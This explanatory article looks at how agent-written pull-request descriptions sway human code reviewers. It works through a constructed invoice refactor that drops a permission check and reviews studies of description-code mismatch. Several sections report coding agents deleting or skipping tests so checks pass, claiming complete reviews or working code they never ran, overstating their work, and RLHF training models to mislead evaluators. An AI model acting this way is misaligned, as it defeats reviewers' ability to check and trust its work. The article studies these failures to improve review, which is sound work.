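# How pull-request descriptions influence human reviewers of AI-generated code, and what reduces the effect

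## What a reviewer sees in a pull request

A pull request proposes a set of code changes to a software project. Someone other than the author usually reviews the changes and, if satisfied, merges them into the project's code. The author also supplies a description, which consists of a title and some text about what the change does and why. Coding agents (AI systems that edit code over many steps and can open pull requests themselves) now make a large share of these proposals, and they usually write the description as well as the code. A reviewer who reads the description first may accept code that she would have questioned without it.

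### From the author's branch to the merge

Programmers keep a project's files, including earlier versions, in a repository. GitHub is the largest host of repositories. To change something, a programmer normally makes a branch, a line of work separate from the main version, then edits the files there and saves the changes in batches called commits. The programmer then opens a pull request to bring the branch into the main version. *Pull requests*, a page in GitHub's documentation, describes two arrangements. Members of a team can keep their branches in one shared repository. In open-source projects, a stranger can copy the whole repository, change the copy and propose the result.

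Opening the pull request normally starts automated checks. A server builds the software and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. Many teams want the checks to pass before a person reviews the change. The reviewer then reads it, comments on particular lines, and either asks for revisions or approves it. If the author revises the change, the checks run again and the reviewer reads the new version. Throughout, GitHub shows whether the change can be merged and lists any missing approvals or other obstacles.

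*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review back to the formal inspection meetings that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a trained moderator led a small team through fixed steps, beginning with an overview of the work. Later research found that people caught most defects while preparing alone, and open-source projects with scattered contributors reviewed code by e-mail. GitHub's launch in 2008 then made the pull request popular. Without a meeting, the pull-request description roughly takes the place of the overview, and the reviewer reads it alone, without the author there to answer questions.

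### What she has to go on

A pull request on GitHub opens on the Conversation tab, with the description at the top and the comments and reviews below. Other tabs hold the commits, the results of automated checks and any alerts from code-scanning tools. The "Files changed" tab shows the code as a diff, a line-by-line display with added lines in green with a plus sign and removed lines in red with a minus sign. The files are in alphabetical order, according to GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests*, so the most important change may be far down the list. The description may be the reviewer's only guide to where to look.

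The linked issue and the author's history also help her. The issue is an entry in the project's task list that reports a bug or requests a feature. Somebody usually wrote it before the code existed, so it records what people wanted, independent of what the author went on to do. The author's history matters because a reviewer reads a change differently if it comes from a colleague whose last fifty changes were fine.

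*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research and lists change size, test status, discussion, contribution history and social connections among the influences on whether and how fast projects accept pull requests. The paper also reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-authored changes. Respondents wanted a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing CI, a contributor who answers questions, and a person who will own the code after the merge. These answers are self-reports and reactions to scenarios, so they record what reviewers believe they look for, which may differ from what influences their decisions in practice.

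Rahman and colleagues also separate reviewability from correctness. A pull request is reviewable to the extent that it has enough context, evidence and accountable human involvement for a reviewer to use their time well. A correct change can be hard to review because nobody explained it. More worryingly, a good explanation makes a change easier to review without making it correct.

Reviewers do need the explanation, though. Kamalı and colleagues report that reviewers often don't know the reasons behind a change, and that understanding this context is still their main difficulty. Banning reviewers from reading descriptions would therefore make this difficulty worse, even if every description were slightly misleading.

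### When one agent writes all of it

Older AI coding assistants suggested a line or completed a function. Newer agents take an instruction, work across several files, run tests and submit the result for review with less human involvement (Kumari, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*).

Some companies say that AI now writes most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that the share was 75% of new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Both companies report their own figures and sell the models whose output they are counting. They also count different things, a problem across the industry that Thubron notes in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code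 is now written by*. The same article quotes Anthropic's finance chief claiming "90%-plus".

Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 started from an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub treats this figure as a minimum because it can only count the agents it detects. It also found that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

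Agreement between the code, new tests and description in a pull request is weaker evidence that the code is correct when one agent wrote all three. Ordinarily a reviewer can check each part against the others. If the description doesn't match the diff, or a test that a colleague wrote two years ago fails, somebody has made a mistake and she knows to look for it. But an agent may base all three parts on a single reading of the task. If that reading is wrong, the code does the wrong thing, the tests check for that wrong behavior and pass, and the description is a fluent explanation of it. The reviewer may then count the three parts as separate pieces of evidence, although together they amount to little more than one.

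Suppose, for illustration, that the tests miss a certain kind of mistake 30% of the time, and the description gives no hint of it 30% of the time. If those failures are independent, the mistake gets past both 9% of the time. If one misunderstanding causes both failures, so that they always occur together, the mistake gets past both 30% of the time.

Human authors who misread a task also write tests and descriptions that match their misreading, so the problem predates AI. But they have track records and can answer for their choices. Writing a clear description also used to require some understanding of the change, so reviewers had reason to take a good one as a sign of a careful author. An agent produces polished text whether or not anyone has understood the code. Rahman and colleagues similarly argue that reviewers may no longer be able to infer ownership or effort from the submitted code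 alone.

Agents can also affect the test results in a cruder way. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a guide by one of the company's developer advocates, warns that when their changes fail the checks, some agents make the checks pass by removing tests or skipping steps. The guide gives no rate, but reviewers have reason to check what happened to the tests before relying on a passing result.

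A reviewer can still check a pull request against material the agent did not write. That may include the issue, the tests that predate the pull request, and whatever the reviewer knows about the system.

### The invoice example

The following example is constructed, and no real project lies behind it. An agent gets the job of tidying up the billing code of a web application. One function fetches an invoice by its number and returns it to the user who requested it. The agent rewrites the function and opens a pull request with this description:

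> Pure refactor. No behaviour change. All 42 tests pass.

A refactor is a rewrite that reorganises code and leaves its behaviour alone. The diff is short:

```diff
 def get_invoice(invoice_id, current_user):
-    invoice = db.find(Invoice, invoice_id)
-    if invoice is None:
-        raise NotFound()
-    require_owner(invoice, current_user)
+    invoice = find_or_404(Invoice, invoice_id)
     return invoice.to_dict()
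```

The old code looked up the invoice and returned a "not found" error if there was none. It then called `require_owner`, which stopped the request if the invoice belonged to somebody else. The new code calls a shared helper, `find_or_404`, which does the lookup and returns the "not found" error. The helper replaces three of the four removed lines, but nothing replaces the call to `require_owner`, so any logged-in user can now get another user's invoice by requesting its number.

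All 42 tests do pass. Some request an existing invoice as its owner, and others request an invoice that doesn't exist, but none requests another user's invoice. The example is the same whether a person or the agent wrote the tests. GitHub's guide includes this kind of error, a missing permission check that no test covers, among its examples of code that passes every test but is wrong.

The diff shows the deleted check in red, so the agent has concealed nothing. A reviewer who reads that line carefully has enough information to reject the change. A second clue is that the function still takes `current_user` but no longer uses it.

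### Why she might miss it

Psychologists have names for several habits of judgement that could lead her past the fourth red line.

Framing is describing something in words that make one judgement of it more likely. The title "Pure refactor" makes the invoice change look like routine cleanup, whereas "Rewrite invoice access" would have drawn the reviewer's attention to access.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first piece of information when making later judgements. A reviewer who first reads "no behaviour change" in the description may become more worried as she reads the diff, but still end up less worried than if she had started with the diff.

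Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Once the reviewer accepts that the change is a refactor, she checks that `find_or_404` handles missing invoices correctly, finds that it does, and never asks what else the old code did.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a pull request, a reviewer might too readily accept the agent's code, the agent's description of it, or the green tick beside the tests.

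The first three could also apply to a description written by a human colleague, but automation bias requires a machine. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people underuse automation as well as over-trust it, and a reviewer who dislikes AI may read an agent's diff with unusual care. Over-trust means relying on a change or its description more than its reliability warrants, so approving an agent's work quickly is not in itself an error if the work is reliable enough.

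An experimenter can't tell from an approval alone which of these was responsible, or whether the reviewer was just in a hurry. To separate them, the experimenter would have to keep the code the same and vary one thing at a time, such as the wording of the description, when the reviewer sees it, or whether she believes an AI wrote the change.

### False, selective and overconfident descriptions

A description can mislead in more than one way, and the reviewer needs different evidence to detect each. The distinctions below concern how the text relates to the code and the evidence, not the agent's intent, since an agent can write a false sentence without trying to deceive.

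A description is false if the code contradicts a statement in it. In the invoice example, "No behaviour change" is false because users can now read invoices that the old code blocked. A reviewer can see this from the diff alone if they check what the code does, rather than whether it looks like a refactor.

A description can also be true but selective. Suppose the agent had written only "Replaces the hand-written lookup with `find_or_404`. All 42 tests pass." Both sentences are correct, but neither mentions the dropped ownership check. A reviewer who checks each sentence against the code will find no error. To catch the omission, she has to go through the diff and check whether the description accounts for each change.

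A description can also be accurate but more confident than the evidence allows. Suppose the agent had kept the call to `require_owner` and written "No behaviour change, as the 42 tests confirm." The behaviour would be unchanged, but the tests don't check ownership and would pass even if the call were removed. Comparing the diff with the description won't reveal this, because the two agree. The reviewer has to read the tests to see what they check.

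Real descriptions can mix these. In the original invoice example, the true sentence "All 42 tests pass" appears next to a false one, which makes it look like proof of the false one. A reviewer who confirms the test count, which takes a few seconds on the Checks tab, may believe she has confirmed the rest.

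## How agent-written descriptions come to differ from the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents for message-code inconsistency, their term for a mismatch between a pull request's description and its diff. They flagged 406 of them, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched. The score picks up only fairly obvious mismatches and would probably miss the invoice example.

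### How the score works

The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates for particular agents are weak evidence about current versions. Gong and colleagues kept only closed pull requests, merged or unmerged, that involved one of the six most common types of task and came from permissively licensed projects with more than 100 stars.

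They then gave each pull request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length is proportional to the amount of changed code. File type measures whether the pull request changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type measures whether the wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "refactor". File type has the largest weight because it is the easiest to verify.

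To choose a cutoff score, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labelled each description aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. A cutoff of 0.61 best reproduced their labels, and they flagged everything that scored below it. They counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned here, so the 1.7% is meant to cover only clear mismatches.

Among those 600 pull requests, the score flagged about 55% of the misaligned ones (recall 0.548), and about 74% of the ones it flagged were misaligned (precision 0.742).

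The true rate is probably above 1.7%. The published ratios imply that the sample of 600 included 42 misaligned pull requests, and that the score flagged 23 of these along with 8 false alarms. So 19 of the 569 unflagged pull requests, or 3.3%, were misaligned. Gong and colleagues deliberately spread the sample across the range of scores, so about 5% of it was flagged, compared with 1.7% of the full set. The sample therefore overstates the score's recall on the full set. If 3.3% of all 22,841 unflagged pull requests were misaligned, the score missed about 760 cases and caught about 300, and the true rate is about 4.6%. That estimate may be too high, since the sample may also contain too many borderline scores, where misses are most likely. It also depends on only 19 missed cases.

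### Two worked cases

The component values below are illustrative. Suppose a description says that the agent added tests, but no test file changed. The length is about right and the wording fits the label, so scope is 0.8, file type is 0 and task type is 1:

*s* = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.54

This is below 0.61, so the score flags the pull request, correctly.

The description in the invoice example was "Pure refactor. No behaviour change. All 42 tests pass." It is a short text for a short diff, so scope is 0.9. It doesn't claim to change any kind of file that the diff leaves alone, so file type is 1. The wording suits a refactor, so task type is also 1:

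*s* = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.97

The pull request passes easily, although the change lets users read each other's invoices. (A crude keyword match might treat "tests" as a claim about test files and set file type to 0. The score would then be 0.57 and the pull request would get a flag, but only by accident.)

The weights also limit what the score can find. If file type is 0, *s* can't exceed 0.6, which is low enough to trigger a flag. If file type and task type are both 1, *s* can't fall below 0.7, however much the description leaves out. The score is a reasonable way to find descriptions of work that isn't there, but a poor way to find persuasive ones, because no component measures whether a statement about the code's behaviour is true. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss subtle mismatches and may penalise short but accurate descriptions.

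### What the mismatches look like

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 mismatched descriptions by type, this time including the partially aligned ones. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made, which they call phantom changes. Another 22.0% understated the scope by leaving out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or otherwise incomplete. Five less common types made up the rest.

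The most common type of mismatch depends on the task. Phantom changes made up more than half of the mismatches in bug fixes and test changes, while understated scope was the most common type in refactors, at 40.5%. The invoice description would count as understated scope in a refactor if a human reader caught the mismatch, since it calls the change a refactor and omits the deleted check.

It depends even more on the agent. The table gives the flagged pull requests and merge rates that Gong and colleagues report for each.

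| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Flagged: merged | Not flagged: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

### Did reviewers see through them?

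Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The breakdown by agent makes it doubtful that this gap arises because reviewers notice when a description doesn't match the code and reject the change.

Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects merged only 8 of those 234. Among pull requests from other agents, projects merged 107 of 172 flagged ones (62%) and about 82% of unflagged ones. Excluding Copilot therefore reduces the gap in merge rate between flagged and unflagged pull requests from about 52 percentage points to about 20.

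Nearly all of Copilot's flagged pull requests failed, possibly because many were unfinished. The paper advises reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[Failed]" and "I'm starting to work on it". It also advises people who use agents to verify that the agent committed its changes. These checks catch jobs that the agent never finished. If an agent opens a pull request, announces what it is going to do and then stops, the result looks like a phantom change, and phantom changes were 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. A reviewer can close a pull request with no code in it without having to detect a false claim in the description.

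The amount of discussion also fits this explanation. Flagged pull requests received fewer reviews on average than the others (0.42 versus 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 versus 0.64). If reviewers had caught false claims and objected to them, there would probably have been more discussion. The differences are small, though, and Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the 234 were unfinished, so this explanation remains an inference.

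Mismatched pull requests still did worse in a regression that accounts for the agent, task type and size of the change. But an unfinished pull request has both a low score for matching its description and a low chance of being merged, so the regression can't show whether reviewers were rejecting a misleading description or incomplete work.

Most of the gap that remains without Copilot comes from Codex. Phantom changes can be at most about 18% of Codex's mismatches, because understated scope (41.9%) and placeholder or incomplete text (39.8%) make up the rest. Perhaps reviewers were rejecting changes they couldn't follow. The data don't show whether anyone was misled by the 107 mismatched pull requests that projects merged. Some reviewers may have read the diff, liked the code and not cared about the text.

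The paper also reports that flagged pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, 55.8 hours on average against 16.0. The 55.8-hour average covers 115 merges, but the breakdown by agent includes only 112, which average about 34 hours. The three missing merges, all from Codex, would have to average about 36 days each to explain the difference. A few very slow merges may therefore have raised the overall average substantially. Gong and colleagues describe the extra time as around 40 wasted hours per pull request, but most of the time before a merge is presumably spent waiting, which takes much less than 40 hours of anyone's work.

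### Are human authors any better?

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares agent pull requests with human ones, which Gong and colleagues did not have. It measures alignment at two levels in 647 agent pull requests from the same dataset and 571 human ones.

Pham and Ghaleb had a language model write a message for each commit from the diff alone, then measured how close it was in meaning to the original message. Agents' messages scored higher than humans', with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, and agents scored slightly lower than humans, at 0.86 against 0.88. They conclude that agents are good at describing single commits and weaker at summarising the whole change.

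The result for whole pull requests is less relevant to reviewers than it seems, because that comparison doesn't involve the diff. If the agent in the invoice example had labelled its commit "Refactor invoice lookup", the description "Pure refactor" would closely match that label, and both would be misleading.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares descriptions with diffs by using language models to turn both into lists of numbers, then measuring how close those lists are. Agents' descriptions were slightly closer to the code than human ones, at 0.94 against 0.93 with one model and 0.83 against 0.78 with another. However, this measure depends a lot on shared subject matter. A description about invoices will be close to code about invoices whether or not the code still checks who owns them. Gong and colleagues tried a similar method on their 600 labelled pull requests, and about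 11 in 12 of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms.

So these comparisons don't establish that agents' descriptions are less truthful than people's, or more.

### Writing before the code is final

The simplest way for a description to become inaccurate is for the agent to write it from its plan, or from an early version of the code, and then change the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 475 merged agent pull requests and found that 214 (45.1%) changed between submission and merge, similar to the 41.5% share for human pull requests. Each revision can make the description outdated unless someone edits it. These figures count revisions, not outdated descriptions, but the paper also found that agents often failed to update related material, such as code comments and documentation, to match the code.

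*AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared their final reports with the record of what they had done. Six reports on agents built from scratch contained claims that the record contradicted. In four of the six, the coding agent claimed that some code worked or had passed a check, although the final version of that code had never been run. One of these four, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made such a claim about a file that differed from every version the model had tested. The claim might have been true of an earlier version.

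An agent can also do the work but be wrong about where the changes went. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied developers' conversations with agents, which were logged publicly with the developers' consent. In one, the agent pushed a fix and told the user it was "already on that PR", but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. In another, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request tracked a branch in a different copy of the repository, so it hadn't changed. A reviewer can catch errors like these by checking that the diff contains the promised change.

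### Leaving things out

A description has to omit most of the diff, so the agent must choose which changes to mention. It chooses with the same understanding of the task it had when it wrote the code. If it regarded `require_owner` as part of the boilerplate that `find_or_404` replaced, it had no reason to mention the deletion. This suggests that the agent is most likely to omit the consequences it failed to notice, though none of these studies tests that inference directly.

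Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents also lose information by assembling descriptions from their commit messages instead of from the whole change, so a description would omit anything the commit messages left out. The evidence for this is weak. Longer commit messages were the best predictor of a good description, but the paper defines a good description as one that closely resembles the commit messages, and a longer message may just give the description more text to match.

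Summaries can also describe partly finished work as complete. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the code that makes the tooltip available, not the tooltip itself. In another case, an agent that was supposed to add dropdown menus reported "All changes are in place" after updating one form, while separate controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. Each agent had done most of the work it reported, so a reviewer who spot-checked one or two items would probably have found them done.

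### Training on approval

Stale plans and careless summaries probably don't explain all the errors, since they would sometimes lead agents to report less than they had done. In *AgentSWE*, agents claimed completion in all nine reports that contradicted the record. Agents admitted partial work or failure in another 21 reports, none of which contradicted the record. Nine is a small number, but these errors all overstated the work, and many researchers suspect that training is responsible.

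Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. This rewards output that looks right to raters, so if raters can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training can improve how the output looks without improving its quality.

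*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models from 2023, one for programming and one for questions about long passages. There weren't enough human ratings to train the programming model, so the researchers rewarded it when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this substitute because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests.

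Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each, could write their own tests and run the code, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after. Training barely improved the programs' correctness. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't simply stopped trying. The later programs were harder to read, and the incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote.

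This experiment is evidence that training against a weak check can produce wrong code that people find harder to reject. The students saw only programs, so it isn't evidence about descriptions. The question-answering half of the study is more relevant to descriptions because the model had to argue for its answers in prose. After the model was trained with a reward learned from human judgements of such arguments, evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%, and its arguments included invented and selectively quoted evidence.

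In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, its report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes a more recent experiment. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded while it worked on coding tasks from training, where automated graders score its work. In the text it wrote for users, the model then less often labelled minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, so graders seem to have encouraged certain ways of presenting work, including the kinds of statements that reviewers read in pull-request descriptions. The effects were mostly on style, and the representation was less active in ordinary use. The experiment doesn't show that graders encouraged false statements.

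*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI says it reduced the problem by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues consider the same explanation for the overclaiming they measured in newer models, but they didn't test it.

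### How often agents misreport their own work

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems, and checked whether each agent had opened every file it was supposed to review. Even under a lenient standard, where seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening the file, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

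The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check.

These rates shouldn't be applied to pull requests in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to make thoroughness difficult, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The agents were also reviewing files, not describing changes they had made. Still, the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after its work on o3's false claims, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

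How often a model misreports its work seems to depend heavily on how the test poses the problem. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that writes about AI products, describes a test from Anthropic's system card in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reportedly wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, and the newer Claude Fable 5 only 4.6%. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs. Perhaps newer models have become better at reporting failures that are obvious in the session but are still bad at noticing or admitting what they skipped.

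The best estimate from ordinary work comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared the claims in 435 agent reports to developers with the session records. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. In a separate set of 339 problem claims, which users had challenged and the agents had then admitted or corrected, 69.3% overstated what the agent had accomplished. These percentages include only errors that somebody noticed, so they may under-represent subtler ones.

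Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, including some from the same public logs, for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. Agents had reported their own work inaccurately in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes found. Objections became rarer over time, but the share that involved inaccurate reporting grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and apparent completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. But the growth may partly reflect a change in which tools people use. Inaccurate reports are more common with command-line agents, which make up more of the later sessions, and the trend isn't statistically significant when command-line tools and code editors are analysed separately.

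Yang and colleagues' 37% and Gong and colleagues' 1.7% are compatible because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues had the full record of what the agent ran and saw, and they counted a report if a single claim in it failed. Gong and colleagues used file types, length and wording to look for descriptions that were badly wrong overall. Their method would usually miss a description with nine true sentences and one false one, which Yang and colleagues would count. The studies also covered mostly different agents, and Yang and colleagues examined reports to a developer in the middle of a session rather than pull-request descriptions.

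## How a description changes a reviewer's judgement

We have found no experiment that varied a pull request's description and counted the faults reviewers caught. In the closest experiments, other kinds of text changed people's opinion of the code, how long they spent on it or where they looked. None showed a significant change in how many planted faults people caught or how accurately they judged the code, though one may have missed a real decline.

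### From the description to the diff

Experienced reviewers tend to read the description first. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten of them think aloud as they carried out 25 reviews from their own work queues, mostly on GitHub. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewers first gathered context, starting with the title and description and then moving on to anything linked there. In the other two, they already knew the background. They used the title and description in 21 reviews, the issue tracker in 11 and the pull request's discussion in 10.

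While gathering context, the reviewers formed an expectation of what the change would look like and an idea of how they would want it done, then compared the code with both. In the invoice example, a reviewer who has read "Pure refactor" expects tidier code, and her ideal version might well be a short function that uses the shared helper. At a glance, the diff matches both her expectation and her ideal.

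The same sentence could also help her. "No behaviour change" is a definite claim, and a deleted permission check contradicts it. If she treats the description as something to test, she is more likely to stop at the fourth red line than if the agent had written nothing. The researchers couldn't tell from their observations whether descriptions help or hinder reviewers more often, because they didn't know what faults the code contained.

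The reviewers' next step depended on the size of the change. They mostly read small changes from top to bottom; the largest they read this way had 176 changed lines in six files. They divided larger changes into chunks or sorted the code by difficulty, then started with either the easy parts or what they considered the core of the change. They counted renamed items, documentation, tests and familiar patterns as easy. A description could influence this sorting, since the word "refactor" makes code sound easy to review.

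A description can also suggest the order in which to review the code. One description recommended reading the pull request commit by commit, and the reviewer did so, explaining, "I would at least give it a try without even thinking about it." Repository data offers weak evidence of this too. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa and Zaidman, 2025) found that in about 8% of 23,241 pull requests, reviewers commented on files in order of their similarity to the title and description.

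Eye-tracking research provides limited evidence about how descriptions affect reviewers. In experiments summarised by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, reviewers read mostly in order, scanning all the code before returning to particular parts. But studies of reviewing often use small changes to unfamiliar systems, with no real purpose and no author to talk to, so a description has little context to supply.

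The reviewers stopped when they had checked the parts they thought necessary and understood the change as well as they wanted to. In some reviews they aimed to understand everything, while in others they checked only one aspect or section, or looked the change over superficially and relied on the tests and other reviewers. One reviewer said of a small change, "There are not many things that can go wrong in one line of code," though the invoice fault is one deleted line.

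A reassuring description might make a reviewer think she needs to understand less about the code, and so stop sooner. I think this is the most plausible way for a description to do harm, but it is an inference. Wurzel Gonçalves et al. also chose unusually good reviewers, mostly on colleagues' recommendations, and only five of the 25 reviews ended in immediate approval. Less experienced or busier reviewers may stop much earlier.

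### The missing experiment

A direct test would give every reviewer the same diff with the same planted faults and randomly vary only the description. One group might see a neutral description, another a falsely reassuring one, and a third none. The main result would be the defect detection rate, the share of planted faults that reviewers find. The experiment would also need some diffs without faults, because a description that makes reviewers suspicious of everything could raise the detection rate while causing many false alarms.

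Researchers have run this kind of experiment on other features of a review. For *First Come First Served* (2022), they planted two faults in a five-file change and randomly varied which one came first. A short search of research papers found no such experiment on descriptions, though one may exist. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) also states that nobody had empirically investigated how descriptions affect review effectiveness. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' thinking, including automation bias.

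Cost may be one reason for the gap. Suppose reviewers normally find a certain fault half the time, and a reassuring description lowers that to 40%. By the standard sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 385 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop to 30% would still take about 90 per group. Experiments with professional reviewers are usually much smaller.

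### Faults found with other text in view

The closest substitute is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs by 29 professional developers. The researchers had planted 48 problems across twelve programs, ranging from wrong logic to duplicated code and inaccurate documentation. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked from scratch. In another third, they started from a review written by ChatGPT, which they could edit, extend or discard.

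Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 in the other group, but the extra problems were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems, which independent developers had rated as the most severe.

Developers found about half of the planted problems whether or not they saw ChatGPT's review first. Those reviews already listed 42% of the problems on average, so the developers who saw them seem to have added very little. If they had searched the rest of the code as well as they did unaided, they would have found about half of the remaining 58% and finished with roughly 71%. This is only a rough benchmark, partly because the problems that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people, but Tufano and colleagues similarly conclude that seeing the review first biased the developers' own search.

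Developers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to look in the same places as one another, which fits this explanation. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked from scratch, even though individual reviews in the two groups covered similar amounts of code.

ChatGPT's review pointed out some faults to developers, which made up for the ones they stopped looking for. A pull-request description normally points out none, so if it narrows a reviewer's search in the same way, she will find fewer faults overall.

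But a description may not narrow the search in the same way. Someone who receives a review, which lists problems, may reasonably feel that part of the job is done, whereas a description explains a change and leaves the reader to find the faults. The developers were also reviewing whole programs, with no diff to show them what was new. The sample was small, and the published standard error for planted problems implies that starting from ChatGPT's review could have halved the odds of finding one or doubled them.

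In the remaining third of the reviews, developers received a list of every planted problem and believed that a machine had written it. They kept nearly all of the items but took no less time than developers working from scratch. Tufano and colleagues attribute the time spent to interpreting the comments and checking them against the code. So the developers don't seem to have accepted the list without reading it, even though it was correct.

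In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers something closer to a pull request, but with much less text. They asked 37 students to review six bug fixes for a Java charting library while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each fix came with a short report that included a summary of the bug and the proposed code. The researchers varied whether the report labelled the fix as high or low priority, and whether it labelled the fix's author as a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40.

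Students correctly judged 70% of the fixes labelled high priority and 63% of those labelled low priority. They accepted 56% of the high-priority fixes and 50% of the low-priority ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. If half of the 222 reviews carried each label, accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points higher for low-priority fixes to 19 points higher for high-priority ones, a range that includes effects large enough to matter to a software team. The author's supposed seniority also made no significant difference to accuracy or acceptance.

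The labels did affect how students worked. They spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority fixes and 406 on low-priority ones, and looked more at the relevant tests when the priority was high. With the senior label, they looked more at the methods the fix had changed. So a word or two of framing can apparently make people work harder. "Pure refactor" might make them work less hard, but the experiment didn't test that.

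These results call for some caution because most participants were graduate students. The paper's method section also opens by describing what appears to be a different experiment, about programmers working with GitHub Copilot or a human partner. That may be only an editing error, but it makes the study harder to rely on.

### Opinions of the code

There is better evidence that text changes opinions, but those opinions are about how good or difficult the code is, not whether it is safe to merge.

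Yabesi and colleagues found that students rated the overall quality of a fix higher when it was labelled "high priority", even though the code was the same. When asked, 68% of the students said that urgency didn't affect whether they accepted a fix. Their acceptance decisions are consistent with that, so they may have been right about their decisions but unaware of the effect on their ratings. The quality result is fragile, though, because overall quality was one of six ratings and its p-value of 0.03 wouldn't survive a standard correction for six tests.

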